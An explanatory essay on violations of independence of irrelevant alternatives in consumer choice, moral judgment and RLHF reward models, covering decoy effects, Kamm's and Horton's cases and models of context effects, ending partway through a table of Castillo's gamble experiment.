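# Irrelevant alternatives and context effects in human preference and moral judgment, and whether expertise protects against them

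## What an irrelevant alternative is

An irrelevant alternative is an option that should not affect how two other options compare. Most theories of rational choice include some version of the rule that adding or removing such an option does not change the preference between the other two. This rule is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Psychologists and marketing researchers have spent more than half a century collecting cases in which people break it, and philosophers have looked for similar shifts in moral judgments. Developers of language models also rely on a version of IIA when they turn human comparisons into a training signal.

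Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. One costs 200 euros and runs for 40 hours on a charge; the other costs 120 euros and runs for 24. Of every 100 buyers, 40 take the long-life pair and 60 the cheap one. The shop then puts out a third pair, at 210 euros with 36 hours. There is little reason to buy it, since the long-life pair costs less and runs longer, and only 3 buyers in 100 do. But now 50 take the long-life pair and 47 the cheap one. (The shop and its figures are fictional.)

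The choice set is all the options that a person sees and must choose among or rate. The third pair of headphones is the decoy, the long-life pair that it favours is the target, and the cheap pair is the competitor. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, used these labels in the experiment that introduced the effect. They designed each decoy so that the target was at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, while the competitor was not. In the shop, the cheap pair does not meet this standard because the decoy has a longer battery life.

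### Three requirements with one name

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the version of IIA that matters most for experiments, in 1959. It concerns probabilities. Write P(x | S) for the probability that someone picks x from the choice set S. Luce's IIA holds if, for any options x and y and any two choice sets S and T that contain both,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

In the shop, the ratio of long-life to cheap starts at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and ends at 50 to 47, or 1.06, so adding the decoy breaks the rule. If the rule had held, the decoy would have drawn its 3 buyers from the other two pairs in proportion to their original shares, leaving about 39 buyers for the long-life pair and 58 for the cheap one. Huber and colleagues describe this proportional draw as a standard assumption in the marketing models of the time.

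Luce worked with probabilities because people do not choose the same thing every time. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of choice experiments, describes a study by John Hey in which 53 people faced the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average, they changed 11 percent of their choices between the first session and the second, and none of them repeated every choice.

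Psychologists have more often tested a looser form of the rule, which requires only that the order of the options stay the same. If people choose A over C more often than they choose B over C, they must also choose A over D at least as often as they choose B over D. People break this rule too. In an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, participants chose a low-risk gamble over a sure loss of one cent 75 percent of the time, and a high-risk gamble over the same loss 56 percent of the time. When the sure loss became a sure gain of one cent, they chose the low-risk gamble 30 percent of the time and the high-risk gamble 50 percent of the time. Rieskamp and colleagues find such reversals more remarkable than failures of Luce's rule, which a slight change in the strength of a preference can produce.

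Property alpha, named by the economist Amartya Sen, is a requirement on one person's definite choices. If someone picks x from a set, they should also pick x from any smaller part of that set that contains it. In an old joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie when the waitress offers apple or blueberry, then switches to blueberry when she comes back to say there is also cherry. This violates property alpha because he picks blueberry from the three pies but not from the original two. A person who ranks all the pies once and always takes the best one available satisfies property alpha. Luce's ratio barely applies to such a person, because the pies they never take have probability zero. Rieskamp and colleagues give "property alpha" in a footnote as another name for IIA, but this is loose because their own principle is about probabilities.

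Kenneth Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), applies to group preferences. In 1951 Arrow, an economist, proved that with three or more options, no procedure for combining several people's rankings into one group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking demands, including IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states that if each person's preference between two options is the same in two situations, the group's preference between them must be the same too. The available options are the same in both situations, and only preferences involving the other options can change.

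Suppose three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. They then change their minds only about B, so their rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter still ranks A and C in the same order. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A and C tie on three points before the change, but C leads A by three points to two afterwards, so the Borda count violates Arrow's condition. A straight majority vote between A and C satisfies it, with C winning two to one both times.

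Arrow's own illustration added to the confusion. He imagined a candidate who dies after the poll, and asked that the choice among the survivors not depend on how voters had ranked the dead candidate. In this example the set of options shrinks while preferences stay the same, which is closer to property alpha. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two requirements, though others have defended Arrow. The word "irrelevant" is also misleading, because it covers every option outside the pair, however much voters care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Gerry Mackie about the American presidential election of 2000. Under Arrow's condition, the group's ranking of Gore and Bush must not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, but it also must not depend on what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

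From here on, IIA without a qualifier means Luce's version.

### Regularity

Regularity is a weaker requirement that allows the ratios to change. It says that adding an option must never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Formally, if the set S is part of a larger set T, and x is in S, then P(x | S) is at least as great as P(x | T). IIA implies regularity, because if a new option takes a share n of the choices and the ratios among the old options stay fixed, each old option keeps a fraction 1 − n of its previous share, so none can gain. But regularity does not imply IIA. For example, suppose the shop adds a near-copy of the cheap headphones, from another maker, instead of the decoy.

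| On the shelf | Long-life pair | Cheap pair | Added pair | Long-life to cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two original pairs | 40 | 60 | – | 0.67 |
| With a near-copy of the cheap pair | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.33 |
| With the decoy | 50 | 47 | 3 | 1.06 |

The near-copy takes buyers only from the cheap pair, and the long-life pair keeps all of its own. The ratio of long-life buyers to buyers of the original cheap pair doubles, so IIA fails, but regularity holds because neither original pair has gained buyers. The shoppers' choices seem reasonable, and if anything the fault lies with IIA. Under IIA, an equally popular copy would have left 25 buyers for the long-life pair and 37.5 for each of the cheap ones, so fifteen people would have had to give up the longer battery life because a second maker had started selling a cheap pair.

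With the decoy, the long-life pair goes from 40 buyers to 50, which violates both requirements. Huber and colleagues reported violations of regularity in 1982. They quote Luce, who had written five years earlier that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted. They also noted that if nobody picks the decoy, any shift between target and competitor raises one of the two shares and so technically violates regularity, which is why they predicted the direction of the shift in advance.

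A decoy that attracts buyers can violate IIA without violating regularity. If 16 people had bought the decoy, 39 the long-life pair and 45 the cheap pair, the long-life pair would have gained on the cheap one despite losing a buyer overall. Anyone who counted only the people who didn't buy the decoy would report an attraction effect.

### Context effects

A context effect is any change in a choice or judgment caused by the other options, the order or the wording, while the option being judged stays the same. *Not Just for Consumers* (2013) names attraction, similarity and compromise as the three context effects central to research on preference.

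The attraction effect, or decoy effect, occurs when a larger share of people choose an option after another is added that is inferior to it but not to its rival. The headphones are an example. The size of the effect and its reliability with real products are empirical questions.

In the similarity effect, an added option takes more of its share from the option it resembles than from the other. In the economist Gerard Debreu's classic example from 1960, a music lover is more likely to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony than one of the Debussy quartet. If a second recording of the Eighth is added, by the same orchestra under another conductor, Debussy becomes the most likely single choice, because the preference for Beethoven is now split between two recordings. In the attraction effect, by contrast, a decoy raises its target's share, even though it usually resembles the target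 most and, by the similarity effect alone, should hurt the target most.

The compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option makes an existing option the middle one, and people then favor it more over the other original option. Itamar Simonson showed this with cameras. People were roughly indifferent between any two of three models, but when they saw all three, they chose the one with middling quality and price more often than either the best and most expensive or the worst and cheapest. This violates IIA. It also violates regularity only if the middle camera's share of all choices rises when the third camera is added, which need not happen because the choices are now divided among three cameras.

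Order effects and framing effects arise without any added option. An order effect occurs when people judge the same case differently depending on which case came before it. Someone might judge a white lie to a friend acceptable when they read about it first, but wrong when they have just condemned a witness for perjury. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are described, as when a patient agrees to an operation after hearing that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuses after hearing that it kills 10 in 100. IIA and regularity can't diagnose either effect because they concern how choices differ between choice sets. Both effects violate the simpler requirement that the same facts get the same verdict.

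### Groups whose members are all consistent

Most experiments report the share of a group that chose each option, and a group can violate IIA even when every person in it is consistent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give an example in *RLHF and IIA*. Three messages are guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. Offered only "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. When "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", while the cat lovers, who don't care which word they get, divide evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares are now a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" has doubled although no one's preferences have changed. Rieskamp and colleagues make the same point with cars. If half the buyers care mainly about price and half about comfort, a second cheap model takes customers from the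 first cheap model and none from the luxury one.

However, differences between people cannot produce a violation of regularity. Suppose every member of the group has a fixed ranking and takes the best option on offer. Then anyone who picks x from the larger set would also have picked x from the smaller one (property alpha), so the share choosing x cannot rise when the set grows. The same is true if tastes fluctuate from day today, as long as the fluctuations do not depend on what is on offer. Economists call these random utility models, and all of them satisfy regularity.

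Violations of the two requirements therefore differ greatly in strength as evidence. In crowd data, the ratio between two options' shares may shift simply because people in the crowd have different preferences. But if an existing option's share rises when another option is added, at least some people must have chosen differently because of the addition, provided the compared groups are otherwise alike and the rise is too large to be chance.

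### From comparisons to a reward model

Chatbot developers collect choices on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the common form that Xu and colleagues describe, annotators (people, or language models standing in for them) see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers use these picks, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then tune the language model towards responses that score well. The Bradley-Terry model links the picks to the scores. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two responses, the odds that an annotator prefers x to y are e^(r(x) − r(y)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 1.1 points means odds of about three to one. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. For a list of three or more responses, the same rule makes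 the probability of choosing x proportional to e^r(x), so the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y is still e^(r(x) − r(y)). This ratio satisfies Luce's IIA because it depends only on the scores of x and y, and each response's score is independent of the others on the list. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, point out that any method which sorts items by such scores must put two items in the same order whatever else is in the set.

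Comparisons between only two options at a time can still contradict the Bradley-Terry model. The model sets the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal to the difference between their scores, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Rieskamp and colleagues report an experiment on three gambles with the same expected value, in which people preferred A to B 59 percent of the time and B to C 72 percent of the time. The model then predicts that people would prefer A to C 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini attribute the gap to the similar chances of winning in B and C, which led people to give more weight to the difference in their prizes. Gambles are very different from paragraphs of text, and whether annotators do anything comparable would have to be tested separately.

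The different senses of IIA cause trouble in this literature. Xu and colleagues object that RLHF assumes IIA, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects that RLHF violates it. Both can be right because they use different senses. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's ratio, which holds inside any reward model of this type once its scores are set. The second paper's experiment tests whether a group's choice changes when an option is removed from the pool of comparisons. With simulated preferences over two options, R and B, the trained model put almost no probability on R and favoured B, the majority's choice. Adding a third option, G, to the data changed the scores, and the trained model then put almost all its probability on R.

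## When an added option gives a real reason to choose differently

Morgenbesser's switch from apple to blueberry is funny because cherry pie has no bearing on the other two. But some added options do, and then people can break property alpha without making a mistake. Luce published two such cases with Howard Raiffa in 1957, two years before his rule about probabilities. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss them alongside two later cases from Amartya Sen. In two of the four cases, the chooser learns something from the longer menu about the options that were already on it. In the other two, the chooser learns nothing new but cares how an option relates to the rest of the menu.

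### The diner and the guest

In one of Luce and Raiffa's cases, a customer gets a menu with two dishes, steak and fish, and orders fish. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, which the menu left out. The customer orders steak instead. He doesn't want frog's legs or snails, but he believes that only good restaurants serve them and that mediocre restaurants can't cook steak.

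Suppose half of all restaurants are good, half of the good ones serve snails, and none of the bad ones do. The customer values a good steak at 10, a bad steak at 0, and fish at 6 wherever he eats it. Out of every four restaurants, three have no snails, and only one of those three is good. So when he reads the menu without snails, steak is worth a third of 10, or about 3.3, and he orders fish. When he hears about the snails, he knows the restaurant is good and steak is worth 10, so it makes sense to switch. His ranking of good steak, fish and bad steak hasn't changed. He would also have switched if the waiter had told him that the snails had just sold out, because he would still have learned that the restaurant was good.

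In a similar example from Sen, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee a few hours after they meet. He mentions that she could also smoke marijuana with him, and she goes home instead. The offer changed her view of the man, and she cares who she has coffee with.

In Sen's example, a party guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear because he thinks it rude to take the only fruit of its kind. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. The second apple would make it polite to take the first, but he would learn nothing about the first from it, since he can see all the fruit either way.

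In Luce and Raiffa's other case, an arbitrator settles a dispute between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most they could have had. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the arbitrator can split 10 units in any way and awards 5 to each, leaving both 5 short of their maximum. Now suppose that the second person can receive at most 5. An even split is still possible, but it would give her the maximum and leave the first person 5 short. An arbitrator who wants equal shortfalls will now award 7.5 to the first person and 2.5 to the second. The award has changed even though the only splits removed were ones the arbitrator had already rejected. The arbitrator has applied the same principle both times, though some people would call the new award unfair to the second person.

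Sen (1993) concluded from his examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell from a person's choices alone whether they are consistent, because the answer depends on the person's objectives, values or norms. Someone who cares only about the taste of fruit would seem inconsistent if they switched from a pear to an apple when a second apple was added, but a guest too polite to take the last apple would not.

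### Redescribing the options

Many economists reply that the examples leave out details that matter to the chooser. The guest likes an apple best if another will be left on the tray, then a pear, then the last apple. From the first tray he can take a pear or the last apple, so he takes the pear. From the second he can take a pear or an apple that leaves another behind, so he takes the apple. Described this way, neither tray's options include all of the other's, so the two choices can't violate property alpha. The same approach works for the diner, who first turns down a steak with a one-in-three chance of being good and then accepts one that is certain to be good.

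Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. When the same option appears on two menus, they count it as two options if choosing it from one menu differs from choosing it from the other in some feature that the chooser's criteria include. Otherwise they count it as one. They prove that redescribing options this way can make inconsistent choices consistent but never the reverse, so the consistency requirement becomes easier to meet.

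The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a narrower fix for the guest's case. They would remove the options that good manners forbid, then test the choices from what remains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. The fix also works poorly for the arbitrator's case, because a large shortfall counts against an award without forbidding it.

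Redescription has its own serious problem, because it can make any choice consistent with the requirement. Suppose the description of each option includes the whole menu, so that Morgenbesser first turns down "blueberry from a menu of two pies" and then orders "blueberry from a menu of three". No option now appears on more than one menu, so no choice from one menu can conflict with a choice from another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a violation is then logically impossible, and the requirement is no longer interesting.

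So there has to be some limit on which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness plausibly qualifies, while the mere presence of cherry pie does not. This keeps the requirement from becoming empty, but anyone applying it must first judge which preferences are rational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory can't help with that judgment. The theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it provides no way to check whether the description is legitimate.

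Experimenters face the same difficulty. When a participant's choices violate property alpha, either the experimenter's descriptions don't capture what the participant cares about, or the participant chooses inconsistently among options described that way, or both. The experimenter can't tell which from the choices alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deny both that a violation proves irrationality and that some hidden concern must always explain it. They think an observer can draw only a conditional conclusion: if the observer's account of the person's concerns is correct and complete, the choices are incoherent. Experimenters can still make some hidden concerns much less likely than others.

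### Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility

Moral philosophers also have examples in which an added option matters even though nobody takes it. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to throw a bystander into its path, where he would survive but lose his legs. Many people think this is wrong. Now suppose you could also save the five by turning the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill the same bystander. Many people think turning a trolley in this way is permissible. But if you may turn it, throwing the bystander into its path seems permissible too, because he would lose his legs instead of his life.

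Frances Kamm calls this secondary permissibility. Her principle, quoted by Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, says that an act that would be wrong if it were the only option is permissible when it replaces something else that the agent can and may do, and the replacement is in the best interests of the person it harms. In the trolley case, hurling the bystander is wrong when the only alternative is to do nothing, but permissible when the agent could also turn the trolley. This violates property alpha, with "permissible" in place of "chosen", because an act that is permissible in the larger set of options is wrong in the smaller one.

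Philosophers who accept these verdicts disagree about what explains them. Pummer appeals to contrastive consent (consent to one thing rather than another). The bystander would agree to being hurled rather than run over, even though he may not agree to being hurled. In *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, Graham (2023) accepts that secondary permissibility exists but criticises Pummer's account of how it works. On either view, the third option matters because of what it would do to this particular bystander. If turning the trolley would kill a stranger instead, hurling the bystander would not spare him anything, so Kamm's principle would not permit it.

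### Horton's all or nothing problem

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a problem in which an extra option makes an act wrong. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, lose both your arms saving one child, or lose both your arms saving both children. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) sets out Horton's argument.

1. You may do nothing, because saving the children requires such a large sacrifice.
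2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to accept. Horton imagines a bad person who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. A good moral theory would surely not discourage this person from saving a life.

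The reason for the second premise is that you may refuse the rescue to keep your arms, but you lose them whether you save one child or both. The philosopher Kerah Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that your arms are the only interest at stake that you have a right to put first, so once you have given them up, you have nothing left to protect by leaving the second child.

Without the option of saving both, doing nothing and saving one are both permissible. When that option is added, saving one becomes wrong while doing nothing stays permissible. Pummer notes that this violates Sen's property beta, which requires that if two options are both permissible in a small set, then in any larger set containing it either both are permissible or neither is. Property alpha still holds, because adding the option doesn't make any wrong option permissible.

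Horton's own solution is to reject the first premise for some people. If you are unwilling to save either child, you may do nothing. But if you are willing to give up your arms to save one, you can't use losing them as an excuse. You ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Pummer sees two difficulties. The first is that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others would do more than duty requires, since being willing to make the sacrifice turns it into a duty. Horton accepts this and says that people can still go beyond duty in what they are willing to sacrifice. The second concerns two people who keep their arms and let the children die. One was willing to make the sacrifice, though also willing not to, and the other was never willing. On Horton's view the first acted wrongly and the second didn't, so the more selfish person is required to do less.

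Pummer would keep the first two premises and reject the third. In his counterexample, you can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Pressing either button drops you into red-hot coals, where you die in agony. Doing nothing seems permissible, but pressing the first button seems wrong when the second would also save the foot without any further sacrifice. The third premise then implies that anyone who isn't going to save the foot ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

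The third premise looks right in ordinary cases because the permissible act is usually also the better one. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty, because silence is better than an insult. But in the button case, the wrong act is far better than the permissible one. Pressing the first button is wrong because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason, whereas doing nothing is permissible because a horrible death is a good enough reason not to help. Pummer therefore replaces the third premise with a conditional permission, on which you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither.

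Jeff McMahan suggests instead that saving only one child is wrong, because you ought to do something else, but still permissible, because it is better than doing nothing, which is also permissible. Pummer doubts that an act can be both wrong and permissible. Act consequentialists, who hold that people must always do whatever has the best results, reject the first premise. They rank saving both children first, saving one second and saving neither last, and this ranking gives consistent verdicts for every set of options.

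Horton's reply also makes the verdicts consistent for someone willing to make the sacrifice, who ought to save both children if she can and one if that is all she can do. For someone unwilling, saving one is still permissible when the only alternative is saving neither, but wrong when she could also save both. This change also occurs on Pummer's view. Anyone who thinks that people may refuse a large sacrifice, but may not make it and save fewer people than it could, must therefore accept that an extra option can change whether an act is permissible.

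An option can also be relevant when you have decided not to take it. Pummer varies the case so that by giving up both arms you can save just one child's arm, or that arm and another child's life. Pummer suggests that even if you have already decided not to save the life, you ought to do nothing rather than save only the arm, because saving only the arm arguably shows serious disrespect for the child left to die. Saving the arm might have been permissible if saving the life had been impossible.

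### A test of irrelevance

These cases suggest that an added option is irrelevant to a choice between two others if it gives the chooser no information about them and doesn't change the reasons for or against either. The snails are relevant because they give the chooser information about the other options. The second apple and the extra options in Kamm's and Horton's cases are relevant because they change the reasons. The cherry pie is irrelevant, unless Morgenbesser thinks that a café with three kinds of pie is likely to make good blueberry pie. Someone who switches between two options because of an irrelevant third has made a mistake.

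The decoy headphones are not clearly irrelevant. A buyer who knows little about headphones may see the third pair, at 210 euros, and infer that 200 is a normal price for a long battery life. This inference may be poor if the shop chose its stock to encourage it, but it is still about the product. The result of the test therefore depends on what the buyer already knows, and the same decoy could be relevant to a beginner but not to an audio engineer.

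An experiment must first give both groups the same information about the original options. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because the group with the longer menu can still learn from the added option. The experimenter should state everything about the original options that participants might otherwise guess from the third, such as the exact odds and prizes of a gamble, or who will die in a moral dilemma. It also helps to explain how the third option got there, so that participants don't take it as a hint from a seller or an examiner.

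A commenter in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests another method, which is to let people study all three options before offering them either two or three. Both groups then know the same things, so any difference between their choices must come from whether the third option is available. But if merely comparing the options with a decoy distorts people's judgment, it will distort both groups' judgment equally, and the experiment will show no difference.

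The experiment must also keep the reasons for and against each original option the same. Each original option should have the same consequences for the same people in both sets, and no norm about greed, politeness or fairness should apply to only one set. In moral dilemmas, the third option must not achieve the same rescue with a better outcome for the same sacrifice, as in Horton's case, or expose the person who would be harmed to something worse, as in Kamm's. If participants approve of hurling a bystander only when the trolley could otherwise be turned onto him, they may be following Kamm's principle. That principle can't explain their approval when the extra options would harm other people, as in Peter Unger's cases with several options.

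Experimenters can't list every concern a participant might have, but they can ask a separate group beforehand whether the third option gives any reason to think differently about the other two. If the group says it doesn't, and choices in the experiment still shift, anyone who defends the shift should be able to say what the reason was.

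## Models of how the choice set changes choice

Psychologists and economists have several explanations for how a decoy, an option that almost nobody picks, can shift people's choices between two other options. The decoy might change how much each attribute matters to people, or make the target, the option it favors, do better in direct comparisons. It might also give people a reason to cite for choosing the target, or affect how their preferences build up while they deliberate. These explanations mostly make the same predictions about ordinary decoys, so researchers use unusual decoys to distinguish between them.

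Suppose a buyer scores the headphones from the shop for battery life and cheapness. The long-life pair scores 6 for battery life and 2 for cheapness, the cheap pair scores 2 and 6, and the decoy scores 5 and 1. (These scores are invented.) The two original pairs total 8 points each, so the buyer is indifferent between them.

### Wider ranges

A salary difference of 5,000 dollars probably seems larger when the jobs on offer pay between 108,000 and 113,000 dollars than when they pay between 68,000 and 153,000. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, turn this idea into a model of choice. The range of an attribute is the gap between its best and worst scores in the choice set, and people give an attribute less weight when its range is wider. One formula they offer for the weight is

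w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ / (Δ + ξ),

where Δ is the range, ρ sets how much the range matters, and ξ is a positive constant that stops the weight from becoming infinite when the range is tiny. To value an option, multiply each score by its attribute's weight and add the results.

Let ρ be 0.5 and ξ be 1. With only the two original pairs available, both ranges are 4, both weights are 0.6, and each pair has a value of 4.8. The decoy's battery score of 5 lies between the other two, so the battery range stays at 4. But its cheapness score of 1 widens the cheapness range to 5, which lowers the weight on cheapness to 0.583. The long-life pair now has a value of 4.77 and the cheap pair 4.70, so the buyer chooses the long-life pair.

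Bushong and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to imagine buying a phone. One group expected to pay $490 to $510 and spend 5 to 55 minutes in the shop. The other expected to pay $190 to $810 and spend 15 to 45 minutes. Both groups then learned that the phone cost $500 and that they had been there for half an hour. The group with the narrow price range was more willing to fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. Stewart, Chater and colleagues found a related effect with gambles. The sure amount that people judged equal in value to a gamble depended strongly on which amounts they could choose from.

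The economists Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl assume the opposite, that a wide range draws attention to an attribute and gives it more weight. In their model, the decoy headphones would push buyers towards the cheap pair. Bushong and colleagues find this prediction hard to reconcile with laboratory evidence for the attraction effect, but they suggest that such attention may matter more when options have many attributes.

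### Comparisons between pairs

Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) that an option's value depends partly on how it compares with each of the others. *Local Choices* contrasts this approach with prospect theory, in which people judge each option against a fixed reference point, whatever else is available. To compare x with y, add up the points by which x is ahead on the attributes where it is better, and call the total A. Then add up the points by which x is behind on the others, and call that D. In the simplest form of the model, the relative advantage of x over y is

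R(x, y) = A / (A + D).

The model adds an option's relative advantages over all its rivals to the value it has on its own. The long-life and cheap pairs are each 4 points ahead of the other on one attribute and 4 behind on the second, so both get 0.5. The long-life pair beats the decoy on both attributes, so it gets the maximum, 1. The cheap pair is 5 points ahead of the decoy on cheapness but 3 behind on battery life, so it gets 5/(5 + 3), or 0.625. The long-life pair's relative advantages therefore total 1.5, and the cheap pair's total 1.125.

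The full model also produces the compromise effect, because large disadvantages count disproportionately and a middle option is never far behind either extreme. However, it doesn't produce the similarity effect.

*Pairwise Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) compares options one attribute at a time. An option that scores x on an attribute gets x / (x + y) against a rival that scores y, and the option's value is the sum of these fractions over all attributes and rivals. The two original pairs each get 1 from the comparison with each other. From the comparison with the decoy, the long-life pair gets 6/11 + 2/3, or 1.21, and the cheap pair gets 2/7 + 6/7, or 1.14. The decoy helps the long-life pair most on cheapness, its weak attribute, because the pair scores 2 and the decoy scores only 1.

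The models give different results for other third options. The table shows how far the long-life pair leads the cheap pair in each model. The units differ between columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Third pair (battery life, cheapness) | Range weights | Relative advantage | Pairwise normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1, the decoy | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 2, as cheap as the long-life pair | 0 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
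| 2 and 1, inferior to both pairs | 0.07 | 0 | 0.06 |

A third pair that scores 5 and 2 doesn't widen either range, so the range model predicts no effect. Landry and Webb report that experimenters have found attraction effects with such decoys, but that the effect seems stronger when the decoy is worse than the target on the target's weak attribute. Only pairwise normalization fits both findings, since relative advantage predicts a weaker effect in that case.

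### The option that is easiest to justify

Simonson suggested in 1989 that people look for reasons they could give for their choice. When one pair of headphones lasts longer and the other costs less, neither choice is easy to justify. The decoy gives the buyer a reason to choose the longer-lasting pair, because that pair is clearly better than at least one alternative. This works only if the decoy is worse than one original option but not the other, so a third pair worse than both should have no effect.

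In a stronger version of this idea, people use the target's superiority over the decoy as a shortcut and never weigh battery life against price. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, reasoned that people who took this shortcut would learn little about their own tastes and would fall back on the middle option when they later faced a compromise set.

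Shen and Liu had 100 business students choose products in six categories, such as laptops and toothpaste. About half saw two options in each category, and the rest saw the same two plus a decoy meant to make one of them, the target, more attractive. After an unrelated questionnaire, everyone chose again from the original two options and a new one between them. Students who had seen decoys took the middle option 31 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the others. The gap remained when Shen and Liu looked only at choices where the student had first picked the target, with 28 percent taking the middle option after seeing a decoy and 40 percent without one.

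These results are evidence against the shortcut and suggest that decoys made students think harder about what they wanted. The comparison of 28 with 40 percent is less reliable because the decoy affected who chose the target, so the two groups may have had different tastes to begin with. The comparison of 31 with 47 percent avoids this problem because it includes everyone.

### Preferences that build up over time

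In accumulation models, a person's preference for each option rises and falls during deliberation until one of them reaches a threshold. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend published the best-known example, multialternative decision field theory, in 2001. According to *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, it was the first model to account for the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together. At each moment, it works as follows:

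1. The person attends to one attribute, and their attention may switch to another at the next moment.
2. Each option gets a valence, which is its score on that attribute minus the average score of the other options, plus some random noise.
3. The valence adds to whatever preference for that option remains from earlier moments.
4. The options inhibit one another, and similar options do so more strongly.

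*Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* gives this as P(t) = S P(t − 1) + V(t). P(t) and V(t) list the preferences and valences at time t, and the matrix S sets how much of each preference carries over and how strongly each option inhibits the others.

When the buyer thinks about battery life, the valences are 2.5 for the long-life pair, −3.5 for the cheap pair and 1 for the decoy. When the buyer thinks about price, they are −1.5, 4.5 and −3. If the buyer attends to both equally, the two original pairs average 0.5 each and the decoy averages −1.

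Inhibition breaks the tie. The model multiplies preference for each option by the strength of inhibition and subtracts the result from preference for its neighbours, so an option with a negative preference raises theirs. If preference for the decoy has fallen to −2 and the strength of inhibition between it and the long-life pair is 0.1, the long-life pair gains 0.2 at every step. The cheap pair is too different from the decoy to gain much.

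The similarity effect comes from shifts in attention. When attention is on qualities that favor Beethoven's Eighth, two recordings of it are both attractive and split the choices, whereas a Debussy recording doesn't have to share the choices made when attention is on qualities that favor it.

The decoy's boost takes time to build, so the attraction effect should grow with longer deliberation. If the effect came from a quick shortcut, it should grow under time pressure. Experiments have found that it grows with deliberation and shrinks under time pressure. This is evidence against a quick shortcut, but it doesn't rule out that people are searching more slowly for a good way to justify their choice.

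Later models rely more on which options people compare. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) shows by simulation that all three effects appear if people spend more time comparing similar options. The paper aims to explain why the effects are so fragile that rearranging the options on a screen can cancel or even reverse them.

### Castillo's gambles

Castillo (2019), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested range weights against dominance (the target's superiority over its decoy). In Nottingham, 207 people each made 28 choices between gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of £7 or a 55 percent chance of £12.50. The riskier gamble was worth about 20 percent more on average. Each participant drew a sealed envelope containing one of the 28 choices before starting, and at the end played the gamble they had picked in that choice for real money.

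Some decoys were slightly worse than one of the gambles, such as a 75 percent chance of £6. Others were also inferior to only one gamble but doubled the range of prizes or probabilities. A third type doubled a range but was inferior to both gambles. For example, one pair offered a 65 percent chance of £8.50 or a 45 percent chance of £15.50. Adding a 25 percent chance of £8.50 doubles the range of probabilities from 20 points to 40. If a wider range reduces an attribute's weight, people should care less about probability and move to the £15.50 gamble. If the attraction effect depends on dominance, they shouldn't move, because the decoy is inferior to both gambles.

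The last column of the table compares different groups of participants. It shows how many percentage points more often people chose a gamble when they saw its own decoy than when they saw its rival's.

| Decoy | Range weights predict | Dominance predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, inferior to one gamble | A shift to the target | A shift to the target | 6.8 |
| Range doubled, inferior to one gamble | A larger shift | A similar shift | 4.6 |
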